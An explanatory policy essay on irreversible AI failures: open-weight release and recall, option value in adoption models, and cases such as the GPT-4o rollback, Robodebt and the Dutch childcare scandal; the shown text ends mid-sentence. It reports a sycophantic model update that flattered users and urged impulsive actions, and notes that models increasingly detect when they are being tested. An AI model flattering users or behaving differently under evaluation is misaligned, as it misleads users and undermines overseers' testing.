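# Which AI failures are truly irreversible, from released model weights to catastrophe

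## What makes an AI failure irreversible

An AI failure is irreversible when nobody can return the people or institutions it harmed to a state about as good as before, within the period that matters and using any resources and effort society could or would commit. Irreversibility matters most for policy that works by trial and error, as much AI policy does, where a company launches a product or a legislature passes a rule and then corrects course after seeing the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

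Trial and error offers a way through that dilemma only if it meets four needs:

- someone notices the failure;
- someone can stop it;
- someone can repair the damage;
- someone is left afterwards who is able to apply the lesson.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, relies on a similar list. It separates what a society must know to manage a technology from what it must be able to do. A society can have one without the other. With AI, even the knowledge is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability that becomes apparent only after release.

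Stopping a failure takes time as well as power. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. A user who spots a chatbot's wrong answer can discard it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent that makes the same mistake may already have deleted a file, and its later steps build on the error. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a monograph on AI agents in finance, makes the point mathematically. It assumes that an irreversible act takes no time and that its likelihood depends only on what the agent is able to do. Even the fastest monitoring then cannot lower the risk, because the act is over before a monitor can respond. Only prevention helps, and that includes delaying the act after it is ordered. As the delay grows past the time people need to detect the error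 and react, the risk approaches that of a reversible act. This result depends largely on the assumption, which fits the publication of a secret fairly well.

### Weights, recall and restoration

Much of the concern about irreversible AI failures centres on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on its provider's computers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, has weights that anyone may download, change and run. Some developers also publish the training data and code, but whether a model can be taken back depends on who has its weights.

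*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional". A company can release a hosted model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. While it hosts the model, it can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a bad version, and it loses all of these powers when it releases the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, adds that users can bypass the developer's built-in safeguards.

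Recall means ending other people's ability to use a model or system they already have. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it a little more weakly, as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it, whether or not it succeeds. The Act calls it withdrawal when a measure aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Deleting a model's page from a download site is closer to withdrawal, because existing copies keep working. Bengio and colleagues still regard such deletions as a real barrier to casual misuse.

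Restoration concerns the people harmed, not the product. The United Nations' *Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* sets out principles on remedies for victims of gross human rights violations, under which restitution should, whenever possible, return victims to their original situation. UN guidance on business and human rights accepts an equivalent situation, which is the more useful test because an exact return is rare.

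An AI system can sometimes be recalled when the harm it caused can't be repaired, and vice versa. If a hosted hiring tool wrongly rejects a thousand applicants, the provider can switch it off in a minute, but the jobs have still gone to other people. If a fraudster uses a downloaded model to trick a pensioner out of her savings, her bank can refund her in full while the model stays in circulation. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models, a provider can count a serious incident as resolved once it has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to deal with the remaining risk, so a case can be closed even if nobody has repaired the harm.

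### Sunstein's two conceptions

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can never put the land to another use in that same May. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described this specifically. To guide policy, the term "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, finds two candidates in the environmental debate.

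One sense of irreversibility comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. Sunstein takes his example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined authorities choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it next year, but logging it ends the choice before they have learned what the forest was worth. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." Releasing model weights resembles the logging decision, since a developer who withholds them this year can still release them next year.

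Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something that has no substitute. When a species of tiger dies out, paying its estimated value does not make up for the loss, because people did not value tigers the way they value money. Nor does an artificial watercourse replace a wild river. Sunstein does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable. Parents, for example, take some precautions for their children and decline others, without thinking of a child as interchangeable with money.

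An AI failure can be irreversible because it removes options or because it causes an irreplaceable loss, and either can happen without the other. A developer who publishes model weights gives up options even if nobody ever misuses the model. When a person dies after following a hosted chatbot's medical advice, the loss is irreplaceable, but the provider still has every option it had before. A policy aimed only at preserving options would not cover the death, and a policy aimed only at irreplaceable losses would not cover the release until someone was harmed.

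Caution can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein mentions litigation over logging roads, where a court order protecting a forest could have kept workers from removing diseased trees and so let the infection spread. A regulator who holds back a useful medical model for two years deprives patients of its benefits during that time, and approving it later does not undo their loss.

### Permanent and serious are different things

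Sunstein calls irreversibility a kind of amplifier that makes grave harms worse but doesn't make trivial ones serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but as he remarks, nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. A harm can also be severe but largely reversible. A software fault that froze every bank account in a country for three days would cause enormous disruption, but the banks could put most of it right within weeks if the records were intact.

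The United Nations guidance similarly defines the severity of a harm by three separate criteria: its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediability (any limits on restoring those people to their former situation). Any one of these can be enough to make a harm severe, but harms of greater scale or scope are often harder to remedy.

European law partly merges severity and reversibility, which the guidance separates. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds new uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems. The criteria include the extent of the harm and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. But the same article bars the Commission from treating any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This is an understandable safeguard, because companies have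 an incentive to call their mistakes fixable, but it classes some easily reversed outcomes as hard to reverse. For example, an automated refusal of a benefit may affect a fundamental right even if a clerk overturns it the same afternoon.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. A developed site can often go back to something like its earlier state if someone will pay for it, so it is usually more useful to ask what restoration would cost. The Commission's code groups permanent changes with those that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to reverse. *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) reserves the term "effectively irreversible" for harm where people cannot return to functional equivalence within a period relevant to governance. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) counts a loss as irreparable if what can be done is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never be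 able to tell whether it is enough.

### Whose loss, and over what period

A policy can be fully correctable for society and still be an unacceptable experiment on individuals. If an AI system causes a death, the government that allowed the system to operate can't undo it, but can investigate, change the rule and prevent the next death. For the country, the trial has then worked as it should, but the person who died gains nothing from the lesson, and it is no comfort to the family.

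Whether an AI failure can be reversed depends partly on its scale, because recovery may require outside help. If an AI error destroys one hospital's records, its patients may suffer permanent harm, but the rest of the health service can keep running and help the hospital rebuild. If every hospital relied on the same system, there would be no unaffected hospitals to help, though other countries might send aid. If a failure affected all of humanity, there would be no one outside to help.

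Duseja bases policy on whether a harm can be reversed and how far it spreads. Ordinary remedies suit repairable harms from AI products. For irreversible but localised harms, Duseja proposes strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. For harms that are irreversible across a whole system, payment afterwards comes too late, so Duseja calls for safeguards in the technology beforehand. Strict liability cannot bring back the dead either, but it gives companies a reason to be careful and supports those left behind, as long as courts and insurers still function.

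Whether a failure is reversible depends as much on the time period as on the scale. An applicant who wins an appeal two years after an algorithm rejected her has a corrected record but still no job. Over a long enough period, almost anything looks recoverable. A felled forest may regrow in two centuries, but that does little for the people who were alive when it was cut down. A claim that a society would recover from an AI failure means little unless it specifies who would recover and by when.

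### Four kinds of irreversibility

Four kinds of irreversible failure come up repeatedly in AI policy, and they interfere with trial and error at different points.

| Kind | What happens | Need it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Copies beyond recall | People can keep running a model after its developer wants it gone | Stopping the failure |
| Dependence | Withdrawing a system would cost its users more than they will bear, even if it does harm | Stopping the failure; also repair, where the old skills have gone |
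| Entrenchment | A policy or a holder of power becomes much harder to remove than it was to install | Applying the lesson |
| Catastrophe | The damage exceeds what the survivors can make good | Repair; at the extreme, nobody is left to learn |

Dependence differs from the problem of copies because the provider can still turn the system off, but its users could not manage without it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how this might become permanent. People in the model relearn a skill at a rate that depends on how much of it they still have, so a society that has lost nearly all of it relearns almost nothing. After a decade of delegation to AI, recovery in the model takes centuries of practice without it. That figure comes from the equations, and nobody has observed a recovery that slow, but the mechanism is plausible because surgeons are hard to train when none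 are left to teach.

Entrenchment can happen without anyone intending it. Sunstein quotes a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who observed that officials seldom tear down a project once they have built it, so a late review may change nothing. This can happen even when everyone has noticed and understood the error. Some entrenchment is deliberate and welcome, though, as when a country adopts a constitution so that later majorities cannot easily undo it.

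Catastrophe ranges from disasters that humanity could eventually recover from to extinction. Loss of control does not fit neatly into one row of the table. The Commission's code describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The ability to stop the failure is therefore lost first, and whether people can still repair the damage and learn from it depends on what the system then does.

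None of the four kinds is irreversible mainly because the failure is hidden. Copies come closest, since a developer cannot see what people do with model weights on their own machines.

### One fault in two chatbots

Suppose an update to a chatbot introduces a single error, so that it recommends twice the safe dose when asked about a common painkiller. The chatbot might be a hosted model, or the developer might have published the updated weights, which thousands of people and firms have since downloaded.

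A developer that hosts its model can look for an error in its own traffic, and one user's complaint can lead it to others who saw the same answer. The developer of an open model can't see how people use their copies, so it depends on outside reports and indirect signs, such as the behaviour of modified versions that others have put online. It does get more help, because independent researchers can examine the weights and may find the fault before the developer does.

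To stop the failure, the host restores the previous version, and the wrong answer disappears for everyone. The open developer publishes a corrected version and asks people to install it. Some will install it that day and others never will, and Tse and colleagues warn that applications built on the model inherit the flaw. Slow updating also has an advantage, since users who never installed the faulty update never had the fault, whereas the host delivered it to all its users at once.

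Most people who saw the answer will not have acted on it, so repair only requires warning them. A company that hosts the model may be able to warn the right accounts, but a developer that released the weights has no list of who asked. Someone who took the double dose needs medical treatment. If treatment fails, the harm can't be undone, whether the model was hosted or its weights were released.

Both developers can apply the lesson, because they survive with their staff and knowledge intact. Each can add a test for drug doses before its next update, and a regulator can require the test of all developers. In the open-weight case, the improvement reaches only those who install the new version.

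Once the weights have been downloaded, therefore, the developer can no longer stop the failure. Noticing and repairing it also become harder, though learning from it is almost as easy as before. That may be tolerable when the failure is a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer. If the model is an agent that places the order with a pharmacy or changes a patient's prescription, hosting has less of an advantage over releasing the weights. The host can prevent the next order by rolling back the software, but that does not reverse what the agent has already done.

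## How irreversibility changes the case for learning by trial

Selling a product is often the cheapest way for a company to find out whether it works, provided the company can withdraw it if it goes wrong. If nobody can take the product back, it may be worth giving up some sales to learn more first. The economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out this value of waiting, and the French economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year.

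### What waiting is worth

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each possible outcome by its probability and recommends going ahead if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. It treats the decision as now or never. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an international guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains that when the decision can be delayed, waiting has extra value if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and better information will arrive in the meantime. Even someone who cares only about the average result, and not about risk, should sometimes wait.

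Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights, which would bring 10 units of benefit in each of the next two years. There is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case having the weights in circulation during the second year does 50 units of harm. Safety researchers will know whether the model is dangerous by the end of the first year.

If the developer publishes now, the expected result is 20 units of benefit minus 15 of harm (30% of 50), which leaves 5, so an ordinary analysis favours publication. If the developer waits, it loses the first year's 10 units but then publishes only if the model is safe, which gives a 70% chance of 10 units, or 7 on average. Waiting is therefore better by 2 units. Economists call this gain from being able to decide later with better information the quasi-option value.

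Publishing now becomes the better choice if the release can be reversed or if the researchers would learn nothing by waiting. If the developer could recall every copy at the end of the first year, publishing now would bring 10 units at once and another 7 on average, for a total of 17. If the researchers learned nothing during the year, the developer would still face a 30% risk after waiting, with only one year of benefits left. Publishing at that point would lose 5 units on average, so waiting would be worth nothing.

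Option value also counts against a permanent ban. In this example, waiting is worth 7 and never publishing is worth zero. The OECD likewise argues that waiting is better than promising to preserve a forest forever, as long as there is some chance that development will prove the better use.

There is little evidence on how large this value is in practice. The OECD cites work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on Costa Rican forests, where uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about water quality in an Iowa lake implicitly required compensation for giving up a year's learning equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These are small studies of environmental goods, and they mostly show that the size of the value varies from case to case.

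### Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one decision to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Examples include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. When a disaster comes, sectors using the new technology try to return to the old one, and each has a probability η of being unable to. The paper gives the example of a school system that cannot give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

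Nobody in the model knows at the start whether a disaster will come. The initial chance is set at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so that it also covers lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence that the technology is safe, and the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 13% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. This inference suits a fixed technology better than AI, because ten quiet years with one generation of AI systems are weaker evidence about a later, more capable generation.

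A planner who wants the best result for society should move a sector to the new technology when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O/(ρ − gₒ) + (h − 1) × N/(ρ − gₙ) ]

N and O are what the sector would produce now with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster will come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. The expression in brackets is the loss to a sector that gets stuck with the new technology. Its first term is the value of all the future output the old technology would have produced. Its second term is the value of all future damage in excess of the new technology's output, where h is the damage as a multiple of output. Society's discount rate is ρ, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

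Because η multiplies everything on the right, the caution term shrinks as η falls and vanishes when η is zero. The planner then adopts the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, however likely a disaster is.

The effect is large with the paper's own settings. Suppose a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output and has a 20% chance of happening. If half of such sectors would get stuck, the planner adopts the new technology only if it produces more than four times as much as the old. If only a tenth would get stuck, an advantage of about 23% is enough.

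However, the model assumes that a "reversible" sector, meaning one that can switch back, escapes the disaster without loss. It therefore does not distinguish between withdrawing a technology and undoing the harm it has caused. Setting η to zero for a medical system that has already killed patients would understate the case for caution.

In this model, gradual adoption is best. Sectors with little to lose adopt first, and the rest follow as the fear of disaster fades. With potential damage set at one to five times a sector's output and half of all sectors assumed unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years.

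### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, society should adopt a new technology more slowly if it improves faster. With the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

In the model, faster growth in a technology strengthens the case for delay for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so losses grow faster in a sector that can't stop using it. Delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefits, because most of them lie far in the future and a few years' wait barely reduces them.

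The model supports adopting the faster technology earlier in its first sectors but spreading it more slowly through the more dangerous ones. With the same settings, the faster technology enters its first sectors after about nine years, against 18 for the slower one, because it outperforms the old technology sooner. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead of slowing it.

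The 60-year figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so if a technology grows at 3.8%, later losses hardly shrink in present value. A permanent loss that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology then counts as 500 units today, compared with about 71 at 2.6% growth. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the paper advises treating its conclusions with caution.

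Without regulation, firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is proportional to η, so a sector certain to be able to switch back would pay nothing. The paper also considers a policy that leaves low-damage sectors free to choose and bars the others from the technology until a set date. It calls this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually refers to supervised trials. This policy can improve on no regulation even when a single tax for all sectors would let the wrong ones adopt first.

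### Gans's model of learning through use

The discussion so far has assumed that society can learn about a technology's harms while waiting to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology, because people can often recognise potential misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines what happens if harms are discovered only through use.

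His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share of the economy will use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share, so a rollout to half the economy has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. The planner chooses again in the second period. In this example, full use brings a benefit b of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, does damage d of 3. The second period is weighted by a discount factor δ of 0.9. The prior, μ, is the planner's initial estimate of the chance that AI is harmful.

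Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full rollout brings an expected b − μd in the first period and shows whether AI is harmful. The planner then withdraws AI if it is harmful and keeps it otherwise, which adds an expected δ(1 − μ)b. With a 30% prior probability of harm, the total is 0.1 + 0.63 = 0.73. With a 40% prior, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the second adds 0.54, so full rollout is still worth 0.34. The planner accepts an expected loss now to learn whether to keep AI in the second period. Full rollout is no longer worthwhile when the prior exceeds (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is about 49%.

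If adoption is irreversible, the planner can add users in the second period but can't remove any. The expected payoff from an initial share x, assuming that the planner extends AI to everyone if no harm appears, is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is what the planner would expect without any learning. The second is the value of what the trial teaches. This value is zero when nobody uses AI, because there is nothing to observe, and also when everybody does, because every user is already committed and the planner learns the truth too late to protect anyone. Information is worth most when half of the possible users have AI, but the best share may be higher or lower depending on the expected benefits of use.

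| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first step if reversible | Best first step if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full rollout | Full rollout |
| 30% | Full rollout | About 59% |
| 40% | Full rollout | None |
| 50% | None | None |

At 30%, the 59% rollout is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full rollout and 0.09 for no rollout in the first period. The technology was worth 0.73 when the planner could withdraw it, so the ability to withdraw it accounts for more than half of its value in this case. At 40%, even the best partial rollout has a negative expected value, so the planner should not start.

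An irreversible trial can be worthwhile even if it looks unfavourable at the outset. At a prior of 35%, using AI does more harm than good on average, but a rollout of about 46% is still worthwhile because of what it may reveal. At a prior of about 37.5%, irreversible trials are no longer worthwhile.

These thresholds follow from the payoffs, but some formulas in the 2024 draft do not. For reversible adoption, the draft has d − δb where the payoffs require d + δb, which would raise the cutoff here from 49% to about 90%. Its formula for irreversible adoption would imply a partial rollout at a 40% prior, even though that rollout has a negative expected payoff. These errors do not affect the qualitative argument. The journal version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), repeats that learning through use generally favours faster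 adoption, and does so more strongly when adoption can be reversed.

The model is less realistic in assuming that a trial must be large to reveal much. Many faults in a product would show up among a few thousand users. If a trial covering 5% of the economy were certain to reveal any harm, starting with it would be worth about 0.49 at a 40% prior, even if those users could never go back, which is more than full reversible rollout is worth. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a later article by Gans (2024), argues for small experiments of this kind instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) includes a similar trial stage in its model of regulation.

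A developer can't test a release of model weights on 5% of users first, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them to everyone else. The nearest substitute is to host the model first and watch how people use it. The developer can learn a good deal this way, but not what people would do after removing the safeguards. The developer also has to decide how long to host the model before publishing the weights.

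### Which harms a laboratory can reveal

Whether delay helps therefore depends on where evidence about a harm can come from. Gans points to drugs, medical treatments and building codes as areas where testing before sale works well. A beam that holds a weight in the laboratory will hold the same weight in a house. Some AI risks are similar. Before anyone outside the company has access to a model, evaluators can check whether it gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, finds flaws in software or recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller. They can test a hiring tool on old applications before it is used on new ones. For these risks, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is reasonable and a delay can be worthwhile.

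Laboratory tests are less useful for harms that depend on how people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary of Gans's work, lists the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes a persuasive false story, but they can't easily measure there whether voters come to distrust true stories or whether employers who automate some jobs create others. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once it is widely used.

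Education is a difficult case because both sides use it as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman use it to illustrate a technology that users may be unable to give up, and Gans uses it to illustrate harm that only real use will reveal. If both are right, we would learn little by waiting, and a national rollout may be permanent. The sensible course is to try the technology in some schools while others keep their old methods, which provides a comparison and makes it easier to go back.

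Laboratory evidence has also become less dependable for AI, since models now more often detect when they are being tested. A clean result should therefore lower the estimated chance of harm by less than it once would have. This may be a reason to improve the tests, which Gans also recommends, rather than to rely more on learning through use, as laboratory learning could turn out to be the cheapest kind.

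Learning through use makes little sense for catastrophes. In Gans's model, the planner gets a signal of harm during a period when the harm can already occur, then has another period to act on it. If the damage is 300 instead of 3, a rollout is justified under the formula for reversible adoption only if the chance of harm is below about 0.6%. If the damage leaves nobody able to change course, there is no second period and the formula no longer applies. For such risks, society has to rely on laboratory tests, theory and lesser accidents, even if all three are poor guides.

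Governments can also make trials safer by making them easier to reverse. Gans suggests public funding for several different AI designs, because a regulator who finds a fault in the dominant one may otherwise have nothing to switch to. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, having alternatives available lowers η. Gans compares the problem with nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of technology more than safety or efficiency did, and later choices built on it. Like insurance, maintaining alternatives costs money even while the dominant design works well.

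### Sunstein's precautionary principle for irreversible harm

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. They might spend money, but they could also accept a temporary restriction, a slower rollout or the burden of maintaining an old system alongside a new one.

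He draws a comparison with financial options. An investor may buy land that contains gold even if mining it would currently lose money, because owning the land lets her start digging if costs fall. The purchase can have been wise even if she never digs. Similarly, restricting an AI system was not necessarily a mistake if the system later proves harmless.

Many versions of the precautionary principle give little guidance on how much precaution to take. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein's version adds a limit, because society should spend no more on keeping an option open than the option is worth. In the example of the published weights, society should be willing to spend up to 2 units, beyond the benefits it forgoes, to keep the weights private for the first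 year.

Climate policy slogans about irreversibility can mislead when applied to AI. Sunstein sums up the attitude of those who stress irreversibility as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". In climate policy, acting means cutting emissions before the damage is certain, and waiting lets greenhouse gases build up. With a model release, waiting is usually the safer way to preserve choice, since the decision stays open only until the model is released. In both cases, the test is which course leaves more choices for later.

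Estimating option value requires at least a rough idea of probabilities, which regulators may not have for the worst outcomes. For these, Sunstein proposes a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. The same harm can fall under both this principle and the one based on option value, but the catastrophic principle concerns how large the harm could be, while the other concerns what regulators may learn later.

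### What delay forecloses

The main objection to precaution is that delay also causes irreversible losses, as it does for patients kept waiting for a useful medical model. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes misses an opportunity altogether. An AI system that finds security flaws, for instance, is most useful to defenders before attackers have one as good.

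Caution can also suppress work that would have improved a technology. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Lifting a restriction later would not recover the inventions lost while it was in force.

A proper estimate of option value already includes these losses. In the example of the published weights, waiting was better even after losing 10 units. But if competing models reduced the second-year benefit of publication from 10 units to 7, waiting would be worth 4.9 and publishing immediately would be slightly better. The objection is therefore strong when an opportunity is about to close, and weaker when delay only postpones the benefit.

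A regulator can usually end a delay at any time, but a developer cannot undo a release, which favours waiting when the stakes are otherwise similar. When both choices have irreversible effects, policymakers have to compare the losses. The OECD describes climate policy this way, because money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered and warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented.

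Economic Policy argues that the case for a pause is a case for learning about harms during it, so those who ask for delay should also be able to say what they expect to learn. A six-month hold to finish a specified set of tests meets this standard if some possible result would change the decision. A hold without research gives up benefits and leaves the same choice for later. Delay can be justified without expected learning only when the risk is so large that going ahead would be wrong on present knowledge. In the example of the weights, this is true when the chance of danger exceeds 40%, because an ordinary cost-benefit calculation then shows that publication would do more harm than good on average.

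## Which present AI harms can be stopped and repaired

In Gans's model, a planner can withdraw AI either from everyone or from no one. Actual harms seldom fit this all-or-nothing choice. OpenAI once withdrew a faulty model in about a day, but this didn't help people who had already acted on its answers. The Australian government ended an unlawful debt scheme in 2019, and its victims will still be receiving compensation in 2028.

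### A faulty model update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

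OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because the user data were positive. One likely cause of the fault was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on users' approval, so a larger trial of the same design would probably have found more satisfied users.

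The rollback repaired the software, but OpenAI's account doesn't include an estimate of how many people had acted on bad advice before it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so serious harm to one in a million would have affected 500 people.

### Wrongful decisions by governments

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used a fixed calculation instead of a trained model, but it is one of the best-documented cases of repairing a mistake that a computer repeated hundreds of thousands of times. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26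 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If she could not explain the difference, the government treated it as a debt.

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and a tribunal later rejected it in many cases. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that it was certainly clear by 2017 that the scheme had no legal basis, more than two years before the government ended it. By the time the scheme ended, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

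The government announced refunds in 2020, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation, for which about 125,000 people had registered (The New Daily, 2026). Most eligible claimants can choose between a quick fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence. The administrator expects to pay the last assessed claims by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

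Money cannot repair some of the harm. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with Robodebt claims. The settlement covers funeral costs and lets people close to the dead claim for psychiatric illness, but the judge said no sum could be adequate.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted longer. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay their benefits, sometimes over tiny mistakes. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) blames an algorithm meant to find cheats, but that is only part of the explanation. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), an official inquiry into the children taken into care, also describes years of political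 pressure over fraud and laws that left officials treating small errors as proof of fraud. Parents and campaigners complained throughout, but the government did not act.

The scandal became public in 2018, and the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims. It expected a few thousand victims, but by the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and officials had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each victim is due at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The formula is the amount a parent wrongly lost, plus 25%, plus €500 for every half-year of distress.

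Officials have struggled to work out who was harmed. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's answers to questions from parliament, shows that a quick first check missed 14,805 people whom a fuller review later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. Officials may also have compensated many people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found at least 20,000 such cases. The finance ministry replied that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

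The repair effort had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the main compensation payments made up roughly a quarter of that. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a figure.

*Far more children taken from homes of victims* (NL Times, 2022) reported that authorities placed 2,090 children of parents affected by the scandal in care between 2015 and June 2022, and that 645 of them were still away from home at the end of that period. The inquiry found that the scandal had contributed to the removal in nearly every family it interviewed, though those families may not be typical of all 2,090 cases. According to the inquiry, many of the children never finished their education, and some relationships with parents and siblings were beyond repair. One parent told the inquiry that debts can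 be repaid sooner or later, but the time with her son was gone.

### Hiring tools and AI tutors

A rejected applicant can tell little about whether a hiring tool is biased, because bias appears in how the tool treats whole groups and she sees only her own result. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant exposed this when she reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, sued in 2022. The company settled the next year for $365,000, an average of less than $2,000 for each of the more than 200 rejected applicants.

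The test worked because the rule was crude. A trained model may use dozens of details that correlate with age, and changing one of them may not alter its output. An employer that keeps records of every application can compare rejection rates across groups and then contact the people affected. Without those records, it may be impossible to prove the bias or find the people it harmed.

A careful trial of AI tutoring can find harm and still leave its cause uncertain. The University of Maryland built a study assistant that answered questions using each instructor's course materials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for a study before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses.

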